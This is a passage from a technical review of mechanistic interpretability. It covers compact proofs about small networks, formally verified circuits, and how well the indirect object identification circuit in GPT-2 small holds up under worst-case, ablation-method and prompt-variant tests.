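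Proofs based on this explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and took about a third as long as running every pair. For roughly half of the networks, the lower bound on accuracy was 0%, although all of them answered correctly. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. The researchers had used the failed proofs to find networks they did not yet understand.

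The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, since a more skilful proof might have used the same explanation better. They also repeated the interventions that earlier researchers had used to test the explanation, but on a network where it could not be true. Unlike the bound, the intervention results still favoured the explanation. Agreement with these interventions was therefore only weak support for it, though a different result could have counted against it.

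### A proof about an MLP layer

The largest-of-four networks have no MLP layer. An MLP is harder to summarise because it includes a non-linear step. For the MLP in Pizza networks, which do modular addition, researchers had described what goes in and what comes out, but had confirmed what happens in between only by running every pair of inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained that middle step as a method of estimating an area.

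Each neuron mainly responds to one circle and has its own angle φ, and the angles are spread roughly evenly. Adding up the neurons' effects on a logit is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the total for one circle would be

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π, and ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the quantity the network needs for answer c, apart from the Pizza algorithm's extra factor.

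A real network has 512 neurons, so its total is only approximate. Yip and colleagues bounded the error using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so its height can't change much across a narrow rectangle. The calculation uses only the neurons' angles and weights, and the bound holds for every a, b and c.

For the four circles in Yip and colleagues' main network, the proof gives upper limits on the relative error of between 48% and 70%. The actual errors, measured by running every pair of inputs, were between 3% and 5%. The proof is loose partly because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues couldn't calculate by how much without much more computation. The proof limits the error in the MLP's output but doesn't establish the whole network's accuracy.

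They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. For 82% of the circles in those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10%, and the median bound for these circles was 40%.

### Circuits certified around particular images

Gross, Wu, Yip and their colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for particular tasks. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used existing software for verifying neural networks to search for circuits automatically. They guarantee faithfulness, meaning that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous domain.

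To check this, they join the full network and a copy of the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then searches the domain for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds.

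The domains are small. Each one contains three test images of the same kind, such as three pictures of the same digit, and every image that differs from one of them by at most a fixed amount in each pixel. For the colour photographs of objects and animals, the changed images look almost identical to the originals. Hadad and colleagues compared the certified circuits with ordinary circuits they had found by testing only the three images.

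| Task | Parts in the network | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary circuits that met the guarantee | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Objects and animals | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

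Most of the ordinary circuits matched the network on the three images but failed on some inputs very close to them. All the certified circuits met the guarantee and were only slightly larger on average, with about 16 neurons instead of 13 for the digits. The tolerance was generous, though. For the digits, the circuit's logit for the right digit could differ from the network's by up to 2, which is enough to change the predicted digit when the scores are close.

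The size of the circuit also depended on the size of the domain. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel for the digits, none of the ordinary circuits met the guarantee, and the certified circuits grew to about 29 of the 34 neurons on average. A circuit that large explains very little because it contains most of the network.

A separate guarantee covers the values that replace the parts outside the circuit during ablation. The image stays fixed, and those parts can take any values they would have on some image in the surrounding domain. Depending on the task, between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or average replacements met this guarantee. These percentages exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which happened for 31% of the object and animal circuits.

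Hadad and colleagues also studied minimality, meaning that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing parts one at a time can miss a pair that cancel each other, because removing either one alone changes the output. They proved that their search avoids this problem under certain conditions. One is that any values two groups of parts can take separately must also be possible together. This is a strong assumption for a network whose parts respond to the same image.

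Their toy example also shows that even a proof covering all inputs can leave open which circuit is the better explanation. The network receives two bits and outputs the second. One of its parts computes this output alone, and two others compute it together in a different way. Both circuits match the network on every input, and removing any part from either one breaks the match.

### The limits of scale, and heuristic explanations

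By late 2026, these methods had worked only on very small networks. The largest-of-four network has 8,320 parameters, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Verification software is limited because checking such properties exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Hadad and colleagues stopped most checks after 45 seconds and acknowledge that current tools can't handle the most advanced models.

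*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing compact proofs as the main obstacle to using them on larger models, since researchers had written all the earlier ones by hand. It proposes deriving proofs from sparse crosscoders, which are trained to describe the activity of several layers with one shared set of features. This could automate part of the work, but a proof would still have to account for whatever the features leave out.

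As another response, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical cases. They refer to work by the Alignment Research Center, which funded their project. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied estimates that assume two quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a reason to think otherwise. A new argument can change such an estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid.

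Suppose a network gives a wrong answer only when two components fail together, and each fails on 1% of inputs. We can prove from this that the error rate is at most 1%. The heuristic estimate assumes the failures are independent, which gives 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If a researcher then discovers that the same unusual inputs disrupt both components, they must raise the estimate, possibly to 1%. For the 100 small errors described earlier, assuming independence gives a typical total of 0.1 instead of a worst case of 1, so the estimate doesn't become useless after a few steps.

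A heuristic explanation lacks the guarantee of a proof. It estimates average behaviour over a task distribution, and it can be badly wrong when errors are related in a way nobody has noticed. It can't establish a domain claim, which must also hold on the rare inputs where many errors point the same way. Explanations are still hard to find even without requiring proof, as ARC's difficulties with its tiny AlgZoo networks show.

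## Tests on sampled prompts: indirect object identification

GPT-2 small is too large for current compact proofs and accepts too many prompts to test every one, so researchers test explanations of it on samples. The best-studied example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

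### How the circuit chooses the name

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit's 26 attention heads fall into seven classes, and each class mainly works at one position in the sentence.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Writes |
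|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | the place of the first "John" |
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | that the word before was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | the place of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | last word | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | last word | "Mary" | "Mary" |
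| Negative name mover heads | 2 | last word | "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | last word | names, in varying ways | mostly the right name, if ablation removes the name movers |

When the network reaches the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first one and record its position. The induction heads get the same information indirectly. The previous token heads have already copied "John" to the position of the next word, "went", and the induction heads find this copy when "John" comes up again.

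At the last word, the S-inhibition heads pick up this record (S stands for "subject", here John, who gives the drink) and change where the name movers attend. The name movers would otherwise divide their attention between the names, but with this signal they put 59% of it on the right name on average. They then copy whatever they attend to. The negative name movers counteract them, and Wang and colleagues guess that this keeps the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

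Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits, using a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen target, so that no other head received the change. This identified the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on.

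The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name or a particular place in the sentence. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The table gives the average logit difference.

| | Place signal unchanged | Place signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name signal random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
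| Name signal inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the place signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while inverting the name signal lowers it by only about 2. The network therefore does step 2 mostly by avoiding the place where the repeated name first appeared, which the three-step summary leaves out. The place signal also seems to encode relative position, since outputs from sentences with longer openings worked just as well as long as the distance between the two "Johns" stayed the same.

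The task also depends on the MLP layers, which the explanation leaves out. The network still did the task well when any single MLP layer after the first was ablated, but it could not do it when all of them were ablated together.

### The test sentences and the three criteria

In most of the 15 templates, two people go somewhere, work there or find something, and then one gives the other an object. Either the giver or the recipient can be named first. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects come from hand-made lists of 20 common words. Each word is a single token, so that positions line up when researchers average over sentences. If there are 20 places and 20 objects, the procedure can produce about 100 million different sentences.

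When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovers 87% of the full network's value. This measure compares only the two names and ignores all other words. The full network gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and much of the rest goes to words such as "the" and "her".

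To apply the completeness criterion in full, Wang and colleagues would have had to remove every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million in all, from both the circuit and the network. They tested only some of these subsets, which they chose in three ways. They removed random sets of heads, removed whole classes such as all the name movers, and used a greedy search that built up sets one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible.

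Removing random sets of heads or whole classes produced only small mismatches between the circuit and the network, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart, nearly the network's entire logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret them. Completeness requires a match for every subset, so tests on a handful of random subsets are only weak evidence for it.

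Their third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to matter in some setting. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove first, so that also removing this head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some heads barely passed.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also compared the circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and a few weaker heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Faithfulness alone therefore gave no reason to include the other 13 heads. Removing heads at random or by class showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large mismatches in both circuits.

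### What mean ablation leaves in place

Wang and colleagues computed separate averages for each template, so the ablated heads still carried information about the template's grammar and indicated that a name should come next.

Suppose a head outside the circuit detects that someone is giving something to someone, and raises the logits of all names. Its output would be almost the same for every sentence from a given template, so mean ablation would barely change it. The head would therefore appear irrelevant in the test, and the logit difference wouldn't reveal its effect either, because the head raises the logits of both names.

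*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* treats the choice of ablation as a choice about how to define the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if they only want to know how the network picks the name, given that a name comes next.

The same study shows the effect in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing this connection's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the network needs.

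Earlier researchers had included this connection in the true circuit and found that automated search methods missed it. But those methods replaced values with ones from other inputs, which gave no grounds for including the connection. When the study defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation and applied the search methods to connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Mean ablation therefore limits what we can learn from the name circuit about other inputs. The circuit describes how the network picks a name once the rest of the network is set up for this kind of sentence. Because it leaves out how the network detects such sentences, we can't use it to tell where the explanation stops applying.

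### Average and worst cases on the same task

A circuit with a good average can also fail on some prompts from its own templates. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the worst of these failures in the name circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a small attention-only transformer, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

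They kept the circuit's connections and gave every other connection its value from a second, corrupted prompt. For each task, they combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which makes a million pairs. They compared the circuit's output with the full network's using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the full network's probability for token y, q(y) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the network is almost certain of one word, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.7%.

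For indirect object identification, the divergence was 5.15 on average and 14.64 for the worst pair. That pair's prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and its corrupted prompt was about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. The full network's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them", and the circuit gave "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million.

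Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects. In the ten worst pairs, four prompts mentioned a kiss and two mentioned a necklace. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on these two. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic.

This is only a hypothesis, since they didn't identify the components and their prompts used only eight objects. The other four of the ten worst prompts mentioned a basketball. Gender may also matter, because in all ten pairs someone with a typically male name gives something to someone with a typically female name, while the corrupted prompt contains only typically male names. Some information about gender may therefore travel outside the circuit.

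The greater-than circuit did better. Its average divergence was 2.09 and its worst was 5.31, and its top answer matched the network's in each of the ten worst cases. Those cases diverged most because the original prompt had a late year such as 1694, which allows only a few endings, while the corrupted prompt had an early one such as 1601, which allows almost all of them. Connections outside the circuit therefore carried information that conflicted with the original prompt as much as possible.

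### The objection to unrelated prompts

Earlier tests of the name circuit used corrupted prompts that differed from the originals only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and object differ, so a connection outside the circuit might carry information about a drink while the original prompt mentions a basketball. The earlier tests did not create this kind of conflict. Much of the divergence might therefore come from the change in the test rather than from a gap in the explanation.

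In an appendix, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the explanation's steps depend only on names. If the explanation is right, changing the place or object shouldn't affect how the network finds the indirect object. They add that the task doesn't require information about either, and that the prompts still follow the same restrictive templates.

This reply is convincing for the choice of name but less so for the KL divergence, which covers every possible next word. The object could change how likely "her" or "the" is without changing which name is right, and the explanation doesn't cover those words. The researchers therefore also repeated the test with matched prompts, where the place and object stayed the same.

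| Task | Corrupted prompts | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | unrelated | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | unrelated | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | unrelated | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The objection largely holds for the averages, since the name circuit's mean divergence is almost nine times smaller with matched prompts. But the largest divergence is still 8.83, 15 times the mean.

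In all ten of the matched cases listed as worst, the circuit also fails at the task itself. The full network's top answer is the right name, but the circuit's is the giver's. In one prompt, for example, Brandon and Rachel had fun at the garden, and Rachel gave a kiss to someone. The network's top answer is "Brandon", but the circuit's is "Rachel". All ten cases come from the same template, about two people having a lot of fun, and eight involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Differences in place or object can't explain these errors.

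Even on the inputs where the greater-than circuit matches the network worst, the mismatch is mild. For a period that began in 1520, the network's top predictions for the last two digits of the end year were round numbers such as 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 22 and 23. All of these are greater than 20, so the circuit seems to capture the comparison but not the preference for round numbers.

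### What a sample can bound

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples researchers need to put an upper bound on how often a circuit fails badly. To find a value that at least 99% of prompt pairs stay below, a researcher draws independent pairs, sorts their divergences from smallest to largest, and takes the value 99.5% of the way up the list. The extra half a percentage point is a safety margin. The researcher needs 1,049 samples to have 95% confidence that this value is at or above the true 99th percentile.

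With 1,049 samples, the bound is the sixth largest value. About ten samples should lie above the true 99th percentile, and there is about a 5% chance that five or fewer do. In the other 95% of cases, at least six samples lie above it, so the sixth largest does too. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Using the largest value instead would require only 299 samples, but the bound would usually be looser.

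The million unrelated pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so they aren't a million independent samples. If we treat them as 1,000 independent samples, the confidence for the 99th percentile is about 93%. For the matched test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew a million pairs independently, which gives near certainty even for the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.05 percentage points.

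A bound on the 99th percentile does not limit the divergence of the remaining 1% of pairs. Collecting more samples makes that remainder smaller, but it cannot bound the maximum unless researchers know something else about the circuit, because a prompt that the sample missed could have any divergence. The largest divergences in the table are therefore lower bounds on the true maximum.

For these templates, checking every sentence would take less computation than sampling. If there are 100 million equally likely sentences, it takes about 300 million random draws to have a 95% chance of including one particular sentence. A modern graphics processor could run GPT-2 small on every sentence within hours. This would establish a domain claim about the network's answers on the 15 templates, and a second run with mean ablation would do the same for the circuit's answers. Tests that replace values with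 ones from other prompts would still require sampling, because there are far too many pairs of prompts to check.

### Scores that depend on the method

The circuit's score of 87% comes from one method of testing it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports the same circuit's scores under other methods.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
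| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the giver first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. The test that best matches their description ablates connections at those positions. Its median score is well above 100%, which means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full network does. The parts left out of the circuit must therefore, on balance, reduce the difference. A researcher who started with this test might have included different connections.

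The scores also vary widely from one prompt to the next. On some sets of prompts, the middle half of the scores spans as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large when the full network's logit difference between the names is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the logit differences before calculating the percentage, but this hides how much individual prompts vary. The study recommends that researchers report the worst case as well as the average.

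### Circuits that change with the sample

The circuit that an automated search finds can also depend on which prompts are sampled. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this with EAP-IG, a search method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and then keeps the most important ones. They applied it to indirect object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

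The researchers repeatedly drew new sets of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit again each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. This overlap averaged 0.56, which means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. On average, the circuits predicted a different token from the full network on 44% of prompts. GPT-2 small had higher overlap and fewer differing predictions than the Llama models.

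The circuit found also depended on settings that seem like technical details. For indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven variants of the method with a typical circuit, and the overlap ranged from 0.07 to 1.

This instability is weaker evidence against the name circuit in GPT-2 small than it may appear. The seven circuits in Llama had only 3 to 12 connections each, and they disagreed with the full network on 69% to 82% of prompts. Poor circuits may vary more than good ones. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' circuit has 963 connections when researchers write it in this form. With that many connections, EAP-IG found circuits in GPT-2 small that agreed with the network on 98% of new prompts, according to Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

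### Choosing between circuits by faithfulness

In the same paper, from October 2026, Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They started with known circuits, swapped some of their parts for others from the network, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They scored faithfulness using KL divergence on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network, and treated the one that agreed more often as better.

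For indirect object identification, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 6.1% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts. This rose to 24.7% with averages and 19.5% with zeros. A second comparison covered circuits that four automated methods had found for four tasks in ordinary language models. With values from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so the score is informative but far from reliable.

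They attribute the errors to the effect of ablation on the parts that remain. These parts still receive signals from outside the circuit, but ablation replaces the original values with values from a different prompt, an average or zero. One circuit may perform better than another with these artificial signals, even if it matches the original network less closely.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find the set and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This supports their explanation for these pairs, but they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored signals may have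 supplied information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself.

The rankings they call wrong also depend on their choice of standard, agreement with the full network, which they measured by ablating with values from other prompts. When faithfulness is computed with averages or zeros instead, some of the disagreement may reflect only the difference between the two kinds of ablation. Agreement also depends only on the final answer, while KL divergence compares all the probabilities, so the two can reasonably rank close circuits differently. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the automatically found circuits wrongly ranked higher by faithfulness agreed with the network on only one or two fewer prompts in 100, on average, than the circuits ranked below them. With zeros, some gaps were much larger, averaging 15 prompts in 100 for the edited name circuits.

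By Geng and colleagues' measure, Wang and colleagues' circuit gives the same answer as the full network on 99% of new prompts, all of which put the names in the same order. This is consistent with the circuit's large KL divergences elsewhere, because a circuit can usually choose the right name and still give very different probabilities.

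## Tests on changed prompts

In every test of the name circuit so far, one name occurs twice and the other once. If both names occurred twice, step 2 of Wang and colleagues' three-step summary would discard both, leaving step 3 with no name to output.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat the right name, such as the usual sentence about John and Mary with "Mary was happy" inserted just before John gives the drink. The wrong name had the higher logit in 23.4% of these sentences, against 0.7% of ordinary ones. To check whether the extra words alone caused the errors, they also tried sentences where the addition repeated the giver's name instead. The wrong name then had the higher logit only 0.4% of the time, so the errors come from repeating the right name.

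This is good evidence for the explanation, because the explanation led researchers to a weakness that almost never shows up in ordinary sentences. It is also evidence that the explanation is incomplete. A network that discarded both names would have to guess and be wrong about half the time, but GPT-2 small still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the sentences.

### A circuit that outperforms its network

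In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) generated 200 such prompts of each kind, ran the circuit itself on them, and compared its average logit difference with the full network's.

| Prompts | Full network | Circuit | Circuit ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name twice (DoubleIO) | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
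| Right name three times (TripleIO) | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The network does worse with each repetition of the right name, but the circuit's performance stays close to its original level, so the circuit no longer matches the network. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit still gave the right name would miss this and wrongly conclude that the explanation extends to the new prompts.

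Nainani and colleagues traced the mismatch to the ablation. They call the effect S2 Hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject (John). It arises in five steps:

1. In the full network, the second "Mary" and the second "John" are both repetitions, so the duplicate token and induction heads record a repetition at each place.
2. At the last word, the S-inhibition heads can read both records. One of these heads attends about equally to the two places, so part of its signal steers the network away from "Mary", the right answer.
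3. To test the circuit, researchers ablate every path outside it. On ordinary prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit contains paths into the duplicate token and induction heads from the second "John" and not from other words.
4. On a DoubleIO prompt, the same ablation erases the record at the second "Mary" and keeps the one at the second "John".
5. The S-inhibition heads now find a single repeated name, "John", and steer the name movers away from it, so the circuit outputs "Mary".

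To decide which paths to keep, the researchers have to know which of the two repeated names belongs to the giver. The network has to compute this itself, so their choice of paths gives the circuit the answer.

The attention weights fit this account. Nainani and colleagues divided each head's attention to the position that favours the right answer by its attention to the position that favours the wrong one. For the S-inhibition head in step 2, this ratio was close to 1 in the full network and above 2 in the circuit. One duplicate token head and two induction heads showed the same pattern. The other three S-inhibition heads attend more to the second "John" even in the full network, which helps explain why the network usually gets these prompts right.

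Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that match the network on the new prompts. Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts to 1.621, or 77% of the network's. On TripleIO prompts, restoring 20 connections brought the circuit's logit difference to 79% of the network's. Both new circuits contain all 26 original heads. The original circuit has 110 connections by their count, which make up 92% of the connections in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of those in the TripleIO circuit. They conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well.

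The overlap figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers started from the original circuit and only added to it. A separate search with path patching shows more convincingly that the original list of heads still holds on these prompts. It again identified the original name movers and S-inhibition heads as the most important, and found no new heads that mattered as much.

The algorithm, however, does not describe how the network handles DoubleIO prompts. According to step 2 of the summary, the network discards any name that occurs more than once. On DoubleIO prompts, it receives two competing signals about repetition and usually follows the one about the giver. The ten extra connections carry the signal that makes the task hard.

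Nobody has fully explained how the network chooses between the signals. Nainani and colleagues point to a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name came first, and they found that the network does better when the right name comes first. But in Wang and colleagues' account, a strong copy of the first name should help the network detect that this name is repeated and avoid predicting it, which would make the network do worse when the right name comes first.

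The weakness may be limited to small models. Rai and colleagues tested a similar variant that adds a clause such as "Mary was talking on the phone". GPT-2 small answered 68.4% of these prompts correctly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 99.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100%.

### Variants of the same task

Repeating a name tests a known weak point, but Rai and colleagues changed prompts more broadly, with 32 variants of four tasks. For indirect object identification, they added a third person, changed the order of the names, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". The other tasks were entity binding, addition and sequence completion, in which the model continues a list it has already seen.

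They compared pairs of variants that differ in only one respect. For each variant in a pair, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections, and measured its faithfulness on 200 prompts from the other variant. They compared the result with the faithfulness of the circuit found on that other variant, and counted the transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit fell short by more than sampling noise could explain. The table covers 136 pairs across all three models.

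| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the 136 pairs passed in both directions. If each direction counts as a separate test, circuits passed 172 of 272, or 63%. Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

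Some failures were large, such as the drop described earlier in Qwen's entity-binding circuit between the first and eighth objects in the list. Others may be small, because any shortfall beyond the noise counts as a failure.

When a circuit transfer between two variants works in only one direction, one variant may need everything the other needs and something more, or the two may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. This fits the idea that the longer sum needs extra steps. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, because neither circuit contains everything the other variant needs.

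The circuits' overlap is less informative than their faithfulness. Pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions typically shared 54% of the connections found in either circuit, compared with 45% for pairs that failed in both directions. But Méloux and colleagues got an average overlap of 56% just by resampling prompts from the same set. The models and methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but circuits that overlap by about half can still reflect the same mechanism.

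### Separating mechanisms before the search

Pooling all the variants and searching for a single circuit doesn't solve the problem of transfer failures, as the mixture of addition and entity binding described earlier shows. The single circuit was faithful to both tasks, although neither task's own circuit could do the other task. But 98% of its connections came from the two separate circuits: 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. For other pairs of tasks, the total was between 88% and 99%.

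A pooled circuit can therefore pass the test on every prompt variant without containing any general mechanism. It may also miss parts that only a few prompts need, because the search averages each connection's importance over all prompts.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer and keep the smallest set of connections that carries 99% of the total. They compress these sets into short lists of numbers and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm. An existing search method then finds one circuit for each group.

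When prompts from different tasks were mixed, the method sorted them without any labels into groups that each contained prompts from just one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from the name prompts scored near zero on almost all the sequence prompts, and vice versa. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both kinds of prompt.

The grouping was less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, it mostly kept the two variants apart. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers set the number of groups themselves in these tests because the automatic rule produced too many.

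They treat the groups as hypotheses and leave open how to assign a new prompt to one. Without a way to do this, someone with a separate explanation for each group can't tell which explanation applies to a new prompt.

### Parts that many tasks share

Circuits for two tasks may contain the same components because nearly every task needs them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this across six tasks and five language models. They defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit then contained every component that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

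They did this with both whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and individual MLP neurons. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's parts to zero and compared the damage to its own task with the damage to other tasks. The figures below come from EAP-IG, the search method that Rai and colleagues also used.

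| Parts | Share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of whole components were stable from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but different prompts from the same task used mostly different neurons.

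Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition circuit that were not also in its paired circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The results also depend on the search method. For the same task, EAP-IG and a second method found component circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 average between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

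This weakens the argument that two kinds of prompt share an algorithm because they share components. It does not undermine Rai and colleagues' transfer tests, which kept a circuit and ablated the rest of the network, whereas Li and Subramani removed a circuit and kept the rest. Removing an MLP layer that every task needs will damage performance on all of them, but keeping that layer will not make an addition circuit capable of entity binding. The poor transfer between different tasks in Rai and colleagues' study is therefore a useful control, because it shows that circuits that pass on another variant of the same task do so because of more than the components that every task needs.

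### Descriptions that fail in either direction

The description of what each part computes can also fail on new inputs, even if the list of parts is right. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tests this most directly, by replacing part of a network with a simplified version that follows such a description and comparing it with the original on unfamiliar inputs.

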